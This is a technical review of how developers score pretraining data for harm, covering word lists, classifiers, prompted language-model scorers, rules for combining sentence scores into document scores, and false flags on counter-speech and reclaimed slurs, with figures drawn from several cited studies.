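| Quality: like Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality: like pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The sexual word list removed mentions of women nearly twice as often as mentions of men, and fastText removed mentions of Western women three times as often as mentions of Western men. Nobody judged which of the removed sentences were harmful, so these figures are not false positive rates. Part of the gap may reflect real differences in subject matter, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed was pornographic actor.

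Some of the matches were plainly errors. "Married to" was among the five most common matches for the hate list, which other researchers had refined using a collection of hate speech. The five most common matches for the sexual list included "dick". Every sentence in the test named a person, so some of those matches were probably men called Dick.

The filters also differed in what they removed. Profanity-check, another small classifier, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that fastText flagged. Quality filtering is no substitute for either, because the filter that favoured pages like those popular on Reddit removed 45% of the sentences but kept 69.3% of those that the harm filters had flagged.

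### Language models with a written criterion

A prompted language model takes an instruction and a document as one text and outputs a label. A developer can change the definition of harm by rewriting the instruction, without any training. But the model's earlier training also affects its labels and can outweigh the instruction. In the 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues, even guardrail models' verdicts correlated with the C4 word list.

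Zhang and colleagues tested how well four language models followed three different criteria, each in a separate prompt:

- **Appearance (AC):** A text is unsafe if sensitive expressions are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant. Brief or mild ones are allowed.
- **Intention (IC):** A text is unsafe if its author personally expresses, endorses or encourages harm, or presses others to do it.
- **Demonstration (DC):** A text is unsafe if it gives practical guidance or details that a reader could copy. Requests for guidance, reports and condemnation are allowed.

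The intention criterion is close to a stance field, and the demonstration criterion to a field for usable detail.

To get the correct answers, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate each text from 0 to 10 on six properties, then turned the ratings into labels with fixed rules. For example, a text was labelled unsafe for intention if it scored above 3 for both harmful themes and the author's support, and the support score exceeded the score for the author's distance from the subject by more than 2. Five people then labelled 200 of the texts. Their majority verdict matched the derived labels 82% of the time for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration.

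The published accuracy and recall figures set limits on how often a model flagged texts that its criterion allowed. Accuracy is a weighted average of recall and the share of safe texts that the model passes. If recall is higher than accuracy, that share must be lower than accuracy. On Civil Comments, a set of online comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 91% and an accuracy of 57% under the appearance criterion. It therefore passed fewer than 57% of the allowed comments and flagged more than 43% of them. The same reasoning gives these limits on the false positive rate, apart from rounding:

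| Model | Appearance, Civil Comments | Intention, Civil Comments | Demonstration, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Over 43% | Under 8% | Under 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | Over 37% | Under 9% | Over 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Over 42% | Under 11% | Over 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Over 39% | Under 25% | Over 37% |

On ToxicChat, a set of conversations between users and a chatbot, three of the four models flagged more than a third of the texts that contained no usable guidance. Llama, for instance, flagged a question about how to kill someone and get away with it. The question suggests harmful intent but contains no method, so the demonstration criterion allows it. Under the appearance criterion, models also flagged mild swearing, such as "Life is a bitch but every dog has its day".

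On the same comments, asking the models about the commenter's intention produced far fewer false flags than asking about wording, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep discussion and counter-speech. But Gemini found only 25% of the comments whose intention was unsafe, and GPT-5.2 found only 33%.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at texts for which the intention and demonstration criteria require opposite answers. Models got both answers right for only 6 to 17% of these texts on ToxicChat and 22 to 53% on the other three datasets. Two independent coin flips would get both right 25% of the time, and a model that always gave the same answer to both questions would never get both right. Some failures came from caution and others from leniency. Gemini, for example, missed most of the unsafe ToxicChat texts under both criteria.

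This is a problem for the four-field design, because a model may fill in both the stance and usable-detail fields from one overall judgement of harm. A developer should test the scorer on texts where the fields differ, such as a dry recipe for poison gas or a rant that contains no instructions. The study used only a short prompt for each criterion, and a longer one with examples might work better. All four models are also older than today's frontier models, though developers who score whole corpora often have to use small models.

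### A word list first, then a classifier

Developers can save most of the compute a good classifier would use by running it only on documents flagged by a word list. The biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* runs its classifier only on pretraining documents with two or more listed terms, about one in twelve.

O'Brien and colleagues built the list by having Llama 3.3 70B extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on biology that could be misused, then check whether each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in the biology papers they compared came from those 15,231 papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, including ordinary ones such as "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies", so filtering by the list alone would remove a lot of harmless science.

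The second stage is a fine-tuned ModernBERT encoder. To train it, the team collected about 75,000 web documents that the word list had selected, and Llama labeled each one. About 89% were off-target. This method also selects training data by keyword, but the labels are for the actual target, and thousands of harmless documents contain the alarming words, so the encoder can't do well just by looking for them.

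In a later phase of training, on about 50 billion tokens, the list alone would have removed 9.36% of the documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%, even with a very cautious threshold of 0.0105. At a threshold of 0.5, the pipeline removed 2.02%. Models trained with either filtering setup learned less about the target subject. Building and running the most compute-intensive version of the filter took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

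The classifier can correct the list's false flags but not its misses, because it only receives documents that the list selects. If the list selects 98% of the harmful documents and the classifier catches 90% of those, the overall recall is about 88%. The list reached 98% recall in testing, but that is weak evidence of its recall on ordinary web pages. The figure comes mainly from the collection of papers that supplied the terms, and the list had already selected the web documents in the test.

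Using a word list to choose which texts a classifier checks means missing harmful texts that contain no listed words. This may be an acceptable risk for weapons biology, since it is hard to explain how to modify a virus without technical terms, but hate speech doesn't need any particular vocabulary. If "vermin" is on the list and one match is enough to select a text, a rebuttal that quotes the word would go to the classifier, which might clear it, while a hateful opinion column with no listed words would stay in the corpus without being checked.

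## Choosing the unit to score and combining the scores

Word lists, classifiers and language models all score text one unit at a time, and the unit may be a token, a sentence, a passage or a whole document. A developer who scores sentences but keeps or drops whole documents also needs an aggregation rule, a formula that combines the sentence scores into one document score. The choice of rule alone can determine whether a history article is ranked as more harmful than an extremist pamphlet.

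### Five ways to score a document

Suppose a document has n units. Unit i has a length of ℓᵢ words and a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, and t is a threshold. Four common rules combine the scores:

Maximum = max(s₁, …, sₙ)

Mean = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n

Share above t = (number of units with sᵢ > t) / n

Length-weighted mean = (ℓ₁s₁ + … + ℓₙsₙ) / (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ)

The fifth option needs no combining. The developer joins the units u₁ to uₙ into one text and gives it to the scorer, f:

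Whole-document score = f(u₁u₂…uₙ)

This example applies the first four rules to two invented documents of ten sentences each. In a history article, a line quoted from a manifesto scores 0.95 and the other nine sentences score 0.05 each. A politely worded pamphlet for the manifesto's movement scores 0.30 on every sentence. For the length-weighted mean, the quoted line has 40 words and each of the article's other sentences has 20.

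| Rule | History article | Extremist pamphlet | Ranked as more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.30 | Article |
| Mean | 0.14 | 0.30 | Pamphlet |
| Share above 0.5 | 10% | 0% | Article |
| Length-weighted mean | 0.21 | 0.30 | Pamphlet |

For a developer looking for endorsement, the maximum and the share rank the documents in the wrong order. The two means rank them correctly, but only because the article's nine calm sentences lower the average. A gardening page with one sincere call to violence could have the same ten scores and sentence lengths as the article, and all four rules would give the two pages the same result. The scores don't show who is speaking or what the author thinks, so no formula can recover that information from them.

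The rankings also change easily. If t is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the share is 100% for the pamphlet and 10% for the article. The length-weighted mean ranks the article higher once the quotation makes up more than 28% of its words.

Scoring the whole document at once helps only if the scorer can relate one sentence to another. fastText mostly can't, because it averages one weight per word. Its average for a document is therefore the length-weighted mean of its sentence averages, changed slightly by word pairs that cross sentence boundaries. Giving fastText the whole article dilutes the quotation in much the same way as averaging sentence scores does. An encoder or a language model can connect the quotation with the historian's comment on it, if both fit in its context window.

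### Why long documents collect false flags

Under the maximum rule, a single mistake is enough to flag a harmless document, and a longer document gives the scorer more chances to make one. If the scorer wrongly flags a share p of harmless sentences, and its mistakes are independent of each other, the chance that it flags a harmless document of n sentences is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a document is flagged whenever any of its sentences is flagged, and errors are independent across sentences. With a false positive rate of 1% per sentence, the chance of wrongly flagging a document that doesn't endorse harm is 9.6% for 10 sentences, 39.5% for 50 and 86.6% for 200. To keep that chance at 1% for 200-sentence documents, the scorer could wrongly flag only about one sentence in 20,000.

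Real corpora contain documents much longer than that. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens. Its counts imply an average of about 520 words for a web page, 1,300 for an academic paper and 71,000 for a Project Gutenberg book. At 20 words a sentence, the average book has more than 3,500 sentences. Even a scorer that wrongly flagged only one sentence in 1,000 would flag 97% of harmless books of that length.

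Mistakes are rarely independent, though. A document tends to keep to one subject and one vocabulary, so a scorer that misreads one sentence about breast cancer will probably misread the next. As an extreme case, suppose that all the mistakes occur in one document in 20, on a subject where the scorer gets 20% of sentences wrong. The overall rate is still 1% per sentence, but the chance of a false flag is very different:

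| Harmless sentences in the document | Independent mistakes | Mistakes confined to one document in 20 | Within the difficult subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.5% | 89% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 5.0% | Almost 100% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 5.0% | Almost 100% |

Correlated mistakes reduce the total number of false flags but concentrate them on particular topics. A developer who looks only at the 5% could think the scorer is acceptable even though it removes nearly everything written about one disease or one war.

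*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) used a yes-or-no equivalent of the maximum rule when it ran a toxicity classifier on every sentence of ten corpora and counted a document as toxic if the classifier flagged any sentence in it. By this measure, 9.6% and 10.5% of documents in two collections of academic papers were toxic, compared with 5.75% in C4 and 1.1% in a collection of image captions. Papers are unlikely to be nearly twice as toxic as web pages, and length is an obvious explanation, since papers are much longer than C4 pages and captions are very short. But the evidence is only suggestive, because C4's makers had already used a word list to remove pages, and technical vocabulary may have confused a classifier trained on Wikipedia and Twitter.

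The share rule has the opposite bias. If a developer drops documents in which more than 10% of sentences score above the threshold, scattered scoring mistakes will almost never cause a long document to be dropped. But a 200-sentence document can contain 20 sentences of sincere incitement and stay in the corpus.

### What developers have done

Soldaini and colleagues trained two fastText classifiers, one for hate and one for sexual content, and ran them on each sentence of their web pages. They deleted the sentences that scored above a threshold, so they didn't need to combine scores. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5 to 7.3% of the content, and 0.0004 removed 29.1 to 34.9%. Small models trained on the more strictly filtered text generally did better on standard tests, but Soldaini and colleagues chose 0.4 because they needed enough text for a three-trillion-token corpus.

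At a threshold of 0.4, their method would delete the manifesto line from the history article and leave the whole pamphlet in place. At 0.0004, it would delete every sentence in both. Deleting individual sentences keeps most of a long document, but it can also remove a claim and leave its rebuttal, so that a reader sees "That was a lie" without knowing what the lie was.

Most of the sentence scores were close to 0 or 1. With such a classifier, the mean score is nearly the same as the share of sentences above the threshold, and moving the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 would change little. A pamphlet's sentences would rarely all score 0.30. They would more likely all score near 0, which would make the pamphlet even harder to find.

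Other developers take the maximum score. Data Prep Kit's *Hate, Abuse, and Profanity (HAP) Annotation* describes a tool that splits each document into sentences, scores each from 0 to 1 and gives the document the highest score. When Mendu and colleagues tested Perspective API on web pages, they cut each page into chunks of 500 characters, or about 80 words, and took the highest chunk score. They chose 0.4 as the threshold because it worked best on separate development data. Perspective still missed about half of the Toxic pages. Taking the maximum doesn't help if the scorer gives every chunk of a fraud guide a low score.

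Maini and colleagues used an embedding classifier, a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers and scores those numbers. Because the classifier can process only a limited length, they split longer texts into chunks and kept the highest chunk score. The final score was the higher of this and a score from the language model Qwen 2.5-7B. Adding a second scorer creates more chances for a false flag, as adding more sentences does, because either scorer can flag the document by itself.

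The first version of their paper shows how this combined scorer treated 3,001 held-out texts that GPT-4o-mini had already scored from 0 to 5. The combined scorer gave 269 of them a 4 or a 5. These are the scores GPT-4o-mini had given the same 269 texts:

| GPT-4o-mini's score | Texts the combined scorer gave 4 or 5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 49 |
| 3 | 50 |
| 4 or 5 | 67 |

Taking GPT-4o-mini's scores as correct, precision at this level was 25% (67 of 269 flagged texts). More of the flagged texts had a reference score of 0 than a 4 or 5. Recall was 94%, as the combined scorer found 67 of the 71 texts in the whole set with a reference score of 4 or 5.

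Each scorer alone was more precise than the combination but missed more. The embedding classifier flagged 107 texts, 50 of them correctly, for a precision of 47% and a recall of 70%. Qwen flagged 72, 40 of them correctly, for a precision and recall of 56%. A plain maximum of these two could flag at most 179 texts (107 + 72), but the combination flagged 269. The published results for the combination must therefore come from different versions or settings of the scorers, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The figures are good evidence of what the combined scorer did, but they don't measure how much of the loss in precision came from taking a maximum.

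Maini and colleagues preferred recall to keep harmful data out of their safer training sets, though they wrote "non-harmful data", evidently by mistake. They made the same choice when training the embedding classifiers. In the larger ones, a text with a reference score above 0 counted 100 times as much as one with a score of 0. They add that other uses may need better overall accuracy.

### How much text the scorer reads

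Many encoders have a fixed input limit. The simplest way to handle a longer document is truncation, which keeps only the beginning and in effect gives the rest a score of zero. An article that opens with a long extract from a manifesto and then criticises it may be scored on the extract alone, and a bomb recipe at the end of a long page will be missed.

Mendu and colleagues tested the model behind HarmFormer with two input limits. Its F1 on Toxic pages was 0.83 with 512 tokens and 0.85 with 1,024. Precision and recall both rose by two points, so the extra text reduced both false flags and misses. The gain is small, perhaps because many pages are short. The average web page in *Dolma* has about 660 tokens, which is between the two limits. A limit of 1,024 tokens is far too short for books, since it covers about 1% of the average Project Gutenberg book.

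Splitting a document into chunks means the scorer reads all of it, but it can separate a quotation from its rebuttal. Suppose a quoted slur and the sentence rejecting it take up 200 characters together. If the chunks are 500 characters long and start at arbitrary points, a boundary will fall within those 200 characters 40% of the time. When a page quotes a hateful speech at length and answers it three paragraphs later, the speech and the answer will always be in different chunks. The scorer may then correctly judge the chunk with the speech to be hateful, and the maximum rule will give that chunk's score to the whole page.

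Overlapping the chunks makes little difference under the maximum rule. Some chunk will then contain both the slur and its rejection, but another may still contain the slur alone, and the rule uses the worst chunk's score. Showing the scorer a passage together with the text around it, and asking for a score for that passage only, would work better. Each passage then gets one score, based on its context. This takes more compute, because the scorer processes most of the text several times.

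Chunk size can change a document's score even when the chunk scores are averaged. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) scored ten documents with Perspective in three ways: whole, as a length-weighted mean over chunks of 5,000 characters, and as the same mean over chunks of 2,000 characters. One document of 9,917 characters scored 0.085 whole, 0.243 with the larger chunks and 0.205 with the smaller ones, so a filter that removes documents scoring above 0.2 would keep it only if it were scored whole. The ranking of the ten documents also changed. For eight of them, the mean over the smaller chunks was higher than the whole-document score, which suggests that Perspective gives less weight to a harsh passage when there is more text around it. Nobody labelled the documents by hand, so the comparison can't show which method was the most accurate.

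This matters for older results based on whole-document scores. For example, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports experiments that removed documents scoring above a Perspective threshold, with five thresholds tested from 0.3 to 0.95, although Perspective was trained on forum comments. In that paper, "toxic" means only that a document triggered the classifier. A threshold of 0.5 that works for comments needs new tests before it is applied to whole pages.

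### Can a language model read the whole document?

A language model with a long input limit can read a long document without splitting it into chunks, but it can miss a short harmful passage. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested this with three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences at random into numbered lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens and asked each model for the numbers of the harmful ones. They also gave the models the same kinds of sentences one at a time.

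When the models scored comments one at a time, they missed few toxic comments but flagged far too many harmless ones. In a set of Wikipedia comments that was 10.8% toxic, Llama found 98% of the toxic comments but flagged 37% of all comments, which implies that it flagged about 30% of the harmless ones. Qwen, the most accurate of the three models, flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. If a developer gave each document the score of its highest-scoring comment, and the models' mistakes were independent, Llama would flag 97% of documents made up of ten harmless comments, and Qwen would flag 74%.

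Llama flagged a share of sentences closer to the true share in long lists, and its precision was sometimes higher in the shorter lists than for single sentences. But recall fell as lists grew longer and as harmful sentences became rarer. The models generally found harmful sentences more reliably at the beginning of a list, and explicit ones more reliably than implicit ones. A page that ends with a veiled call to violence after 5,000 harmless tokens combines all these difficulties.

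The experiment tests the drawbacks of long inputs better than the benefits. The sentences came from unrelated posts, so no sentence in a list explained or rejected another. In a real history article, the surrounding text gives the model a reason to read the quotation differently. The models are also small and old by now, and a stronger one would probably miss less. A developer who wants to score whole documents should plant short harmful passages at the beginning, middle and end of real documents and measure how many the chosen model finds.

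### Menus, sidebars and forum threads

A web page usually contains text that has nothing to do with its subject, such as menus, login prompts and lists of related articles. *What's In My Big Data?* found one login notice repeated 1.8 million times in a single corpus. This boilerplate distorts both kinds of rule. If the ten-sentence pamphlet appears on a page with 30 menu lines that each score 0.01, its mean falls from 0.30 to about 0.08. Menu lines change the maximum only if one of them scores higher than the rest of the page. Maini and colleagues reproduce a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The page carries the category heading "Lynchings, Massacres, and Race Riots". A scorer that flags that heading will flag every page in the category, however short or careful the page is.

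The obvious remedy is to remove boilerplate before scoring. Soldaini and colleagues first cleaned their web pages with software that deleted very common paragraphs. These made up about 70% of all paragraphs, and most were headers and navigation. They removed the remaining repeated paragraphs only after the toxicity filter, because removing paragraphs can interfere with the analysis of content. The same order makes sense for harm scoring. Widely quoted passages are also repeated paragraphs, and if they are removed first, an article that responds to one will be scored without the claim it answers.

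Forum threads are harder to score because they have many authors. One abusive comment among 40 is enough to flag the thread under the maximum rule, while the mean may be low enough to keep the abuse in the training data. Mendu and colleagues give the example of a thread about self-harm techniques, where the danger lies in the discussion as a whole, so a tool built for single sentences can miss it.

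Developers first have to decide what counts as one training document. Soldaini and colleagues trained small models on Reddit text in three formats: every post and comment as a separate document, the comments of a thread joined into a dialogue, and the full thread including the first post. Separate documents gave the best results on their tests, so they used those. A scorer given the same separate comments gets the same text as the model, but it can't tell whether "Exactly, every last one of them" agrees with a slur or with a charity appeal. It is therefore better to score each comment separately but include the comment being replied to as context, if the crawl kept the link between them.

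Even a harmful Reddit document can be mostly harmless text. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, collected 212 million tokens of Reddit documents that had failed *Dolma*'s toxicity filter and gave each token the toxicity score that a classifier assigned to its sentence. About 97 million tokens (46%) were in sentences that scored below 0.0001, and 34 million (16%) were in sentences that scored above 0.99. Dropping these documents whole would therefore remove almost three tokens of clearly harmless text for each token of clearly toxic text, going by the classifier's scores.

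### Matching the unit to the purpose

The unit to score should be the text that the developer will act on, and the scorer should read as much of the surrounding text as it needs to judge that unit. For example, a developer who deletes individual sentences needs a score for each one, but the scorer may need to read the whole page to tell whose words a sentence contains.

| Purpose | Unit to score | What the scorer reads | Rule |
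|---|---|---|---|
| Remove instructions for weapons | Passage long enough to hold a procedure | Passage and its neighbours | Maximum, then a second check |
| Drop documents that endorse hatred | Whole document, or a section of a book | All of it | One reading |
| Delete or mask harmful sentences | Sentence | Surrounding paragraphs | None |
| Tag training samples | Sample | Sample | One reading |
| Filter forum comments | Comment | Comment and the one it answers | One reading |
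| Estimate how much of a corpus is harmful | Passage | Passage and its neighbours | Length-weighted share above a threshold |

Using the maximum passage score suits weapons instructions because one usable recipe makes a document dangerous, regardless of what else it contains. The second check is meant to limit false flags, which are more likely in longer documents. It should rescore the flagged passage with more context, preferably using a different model, since the same scorer would tend to repeat its mistake. This rule will still miss a procedure spread over several chapters, so the passages can't be too short.

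Training samples need their own row because a training program cuts documents into pieces of fixed length. Prabhumoye and colleagues added a note about toxicity to samples of 2,000 tokens. If they had scored documents before cutting them up, a calm sample could have carried the label of an abusive passage elsewhere in the document. They also found that removing samples scoring above 0.5 reduced toxic output more than removing documents scoring above 0.5. That comparison is weak evidence for the smaller unit because the sample filter removed more text (4.1% of samples against 2.5% of documents) and, unlike the document filter, replaced it with harmless text.

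When parts of a document can be cut, scoring smaller units saves more of the harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) makes this argument for filtering single tokens. Developers who are unsure can store the unit scores along with the document's score, and *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) released both for a corpus of web text. An average web page has about 26 sentences, so storing sentence scores adds about 26 numbers per page and lets the developer try another aggregation rule without rerunning the scorer. Changing how much context the scorer sees would still require a new run.

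## Measuring and reducing false flags on counter-speech

Counter-speech answers or rebuts hateful or false claims. One reply in the collection that Gligorić and colleagues used begins, "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". Comparing a scorer's label for such a reply with its label for the statement the reply rebuts shows whether the scorer responds to the writer's stance or only to the subject.

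### Statements and their replies

The 1,826 pairs came from existing datasets. Experts wrote the replies to hate. Some of the replies to misinformation, mostly about COVID-19 vaccines, are real social media posts, and recruited participants wrote the rest. Two annotators checked 160 of the texts and found that every original statement in that sample used the harmful words and every reply mentioned them.

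Gligorić and colleagues set two tasks. In the first, a model decided whether a text used or mentioned harmful language. In the second, it did a harm scorer's ordinary job and decided whether the text was hateful, or whether it was misinformation. The model saw each text without its partner. These are the results of the second task for hate:

| Scorer | Hateful statements flagged | Replies flagged |
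|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 22.2% | 24.4% |
| Perspective API (toxicity) | 63.3% | 20.0% |
| RoBERTa hate speech classifier | 73.3% | 17.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 86.7% | 25.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.8% | 11.1% |
| GPT-4 | 80.0% | 8.9% |

ToxiGen HateBERT, a version of HateBERT trained further on machine-written statements about minorities, flagged a larger share of the counter-speech replies than of the hate speech. Filtering these texts with it would slightly raise the proportion of hate speech.

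All the percentages in the table are multiples of 1/90, so the hate test evidently had 90 pairs. GPT-4 flagged eight replies and Perspective flagged 18. These counts suggest that GPT-4 was better, but they are too small to measure the gap precisely. On misinformation, GPT-4 flagged 10.2% of the replies and caught 92.0% of the false statements. A RoBERTa classifier trained on fake news flagged 97.9% of the replies.

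### Why replies fail

GPT-4 mistook 20.0% of the replies to hate speech and 23.4% of the replies to misinformation for use rather than mention. It was also more likely to wrongly flag the replies it had mistaken for use. Across both subjects, it flagged 15.8% of them, compared with 4.5% of the replies it had recognised as mention.

Most of that evidence comes from misinformation, where the rates were 16.0% and 4.2%. For hate alone they were 12.5% and 6.9%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.37). The link also doesn't prove that one error causes the other, since a confusing reply could produce both. GPT-4 also did not flag most of the replies that it had mistaken for use.

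The rate of false flags varied widely with the group targeted by the hate. On a larger set of replies, GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 14.2% of those defending Jewish people and 0.4% of those defending migrants. But it also caught 98.1% of the hateful statements about Jewish people and only 53.6% of those about migrants. The model seems to have a lower threshold for flagging text about some groups, whatever the text's stance.

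Gligorić and colleagues compared the vocabulary of flagged and unflagged replies to misinformation. They conclude that words such as "mRNA", "vaccine" and "gene" led to false flags, while strong words such as "fake" and "lying" prevented them. If so, a polite correction is more likely to be falsely flagged than an angry one. However, the paper's formulas define the two groups the other way round, which would make the angry replies the flagged ones. The text and captions consistently support the first reading, but a developer should test both kinds of reply.

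GPT-4 flagged replies more often when they contained quotation marks, even though these are the standard sign of mention. It flagged 25.0% of the misinformation replies with quotation marks and 9.8% of those without. For hate, the figures were 28.6% and 7.2%, though the first probably represents two replies out of seven. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people tend to quote word for word when the original is especially severe, so the quoted words may raise the score rather than the marks. Scoring the same replies with and without the marks would settle this, but the study didn't include that comparison.

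### Teaching the distinction in a prompt

The basic prompt for hate gave a definition of hateful content and asked for a label. Gligorić and colleagues tried three additions:

- a definition of use and mention, with an instruction that a rebuttal which mentions hate is not hateful
- five worked examples, of which three were hateful statements and two were replies
- a request to reason step by step, deciding first whether the text uses or mentions hateful language

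With GPT-4, the definition alone reduced false flags on replies to hate from 8.9% to 5.4%, and the examples alone to 5.0%. The full prompt, with all three additions, reduced them to 1.6% but also reduced detection of real hate from 80.0% to 77.6%. On misinformation, the full prompt reduced false flags from 10.2% to 4.2% and detection from 92.0% to 89.6%.

The reduction in false flags is better established than the loss of correct detections. The relative changes in the paper fit a fall from 23 false flags to 4 and from 67 correct detections to 65, so the estimated loss for hate may depend on two statements. Since 23 flags out of 90 replies would be far more than 8.9%, this test must have used more than 90 replies, and the 1.6% looks like the original rate scaled down in proportion.

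The share of correct detections lost also depends on the model. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the full prompt removed 73% of the false flags on misinformation replies but lost 27% of the correct detections. Developers who can only afford a small model risk a similar loss. Step-by-step reasoning also costs more to run, because the model writes out its reasoning instead of the single token the basic prompt requires. For a large corpus, it would be cheaper to train a classifier on labels from the full prompt, as Mendu and colleagues did with their own prompt.

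Changing the definition of hate can reduce false flags while causing a model to miss more hate. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) added a clause saying that attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions are not hate speech. Although the clause doesn't mention quotation, Mistral 7B's error rate on harmless texts that are easily mistaken for hate fell from 34.8% to 23.3%. Its error rate on hate with altered spelling rose from 20.8% to 29.2%, so the model had probably just become more lenient. A developer should therefore measure the effect of any new wording on hateful texts as well as on counter-speech.

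### From HateCheck to current models

HateCheck (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known set of tests for this problem. It has 3,728 short English test cases covering 29 skills. In one group of 173 cases, the writer quotes hate to denounce it, as in "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!" Perspective made fewer kinds of error than the research models of the time but still had trouble with counter-speech, negated hate and reclaimed slurs, according to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025).

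Melis and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B, the most accurate of their three models on HateCheck, misclassified 93.75% of such denunciations. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran HateCheck on four newer models in September 2026. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of a model's accuracies on hateful and harmless cases) above 95%. But one, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, flagged 27 of the 173 denunciations, or 15.6%.

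The two results come from different models and prompts, so they don't measure progress exactly. HateCheck has also been public for five years, so newer models may have seen it in training.

MiniMax's explanations show a different fault from the one that Gligorić and colleagues set out to correct. The model identified the hateful words as a quotation but applied the wrong criterion, flagging the text because it repeated a derogatory phrase. Sending uncertain cases to a second scorer would have caught few of these errors, since MiniMax reported a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its mistakes on HateCheck.

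Pairs that differ by only a few words make a stricter test. Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, wrote 163 such pairs in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English in Roman letters. A scorer gets credit for a pair only if it labels both halves correctly. In 72 pairs, the same slur appears in an abusive sentence and in a denunciation, so a word list labels both halves alike and gets no credit for these pairs.

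The best of five simple classifiers got 82% of these 72 pairs right. It flagged none of the denunciations and erred only by missing abusive sentences. When the test also included misogyny without slurs and harmless remarks about women, the best classifier flagged 32% of the denunciations. A scorer that handles counter-speech well in isolation may do much worse when it also has to find other kinds of abuse.

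A frontier language model labelled everything correctly, but it had helped to write the test. Some of the labels are doubtful. The paper's main example of misogynistic use translates as "She was called", followed by a slur. The sentence reports an insult without endorsing it, so a scorer trained to match the label would flag victims' testimony and news reports that quote hate.

### Counter-speech in deployed filters

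Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 and sorted a sample of 928 false flags by cause. Counter-speech made up 6 to 9% of each service's false flags, compared with 9 to 35% for descriptive statements and 6 to 27% for neutral sentences that named a group. Fixing only the counter-speech errors would have left more than 90% of each service's false flags. These figures come from two datasets, and counter-speech may be more or less common elsewhere.

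*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, July 2026), a chatbot study, includes a clear example of a false flag on counter-speech. Given the statement that Hindus are less successful because they are unintelligent, a model replied that this was a harmful stereotype with no scientific basis and explained the effects of schooling, discrimination and economic opportunity. Human annotators judged the reply safe, but Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety filter flagged it, and the system replaced it with a short refusal that cited a policy against promoting stereotypes. The study's main measure of usefulness recorded no loss, because annotators also rated the refusal safe and relevant.

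Across the whole test, the filter flagged 120 of 1,250 answers, and human labels imply that only 16 of those were harmful, a precision of 13%. The test deliberately included many harmful prompts, so this figure doesn't apply to ordinary traffic, and not all 104 false flags were counter-speech. Still, a developer who reuses such a filter on a corpus should check whether it flags corrections of stereotypes.

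### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a targeted group sometimes use a slur for themselves, with pride or affection. They are using the slur, not mentioning it, so teaching a model the use-mention distinction won't protect these texts. It could even make false flags more likely, because the prompt from Gligorić and colleagues calls a text hateful when "hateful language is actively used". Their test contained only statements and rebuttals, so it doesn't measure how large this effect is.

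Wang and Song found that GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. Eight of those 13 false flags were on statements with reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. When sentences differed only in the group's name, the gap shrank to 3.6 percentage points. In Hartmann and colleagues' sample, reclaimed slurs caused 10% of the false flags from OpenAI's service, 6% from Amazon's and none from Perspective.

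To label a reclaimed slur, a scorer needs to know who is speaking and to whom. A personal page or a community forum may make this clear, and a sentence about "us" is a useful clue. A stray comment often doesn't make it clear, and in that case "unclear" is the accurate label for its stance.

### Abusive replies and approving quotations

Some replies to hate are themselves abusive. "Only a coastal rat would say 'Velnians are vermin'" rejects one slur but uses another. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) defines counter-speech as non-aggressive, which would exclude this reply, but a scorer still has to read the reply to apply that definition. A rule that exempts anything resembling a rebuttal would miss it. A better rule is to judge the text's stance towards each group it names, and flag the text if it endorses hatred of any of them.

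Whether to flag insults to individuals is a separate decision. HateCheck's denunciation calls its opponent a bigot, which is not hate speech but may count as toxic. Current models often confuse the two. Wang and Song found 26 HateCheck cases that all four models got wrong, and 24 of them involved abuse of individuals or of targets that HateCheck's definition doesn't protect. Some false flags on angry replies may therefore be triggered mostly by the anger rather than the quoted hate.

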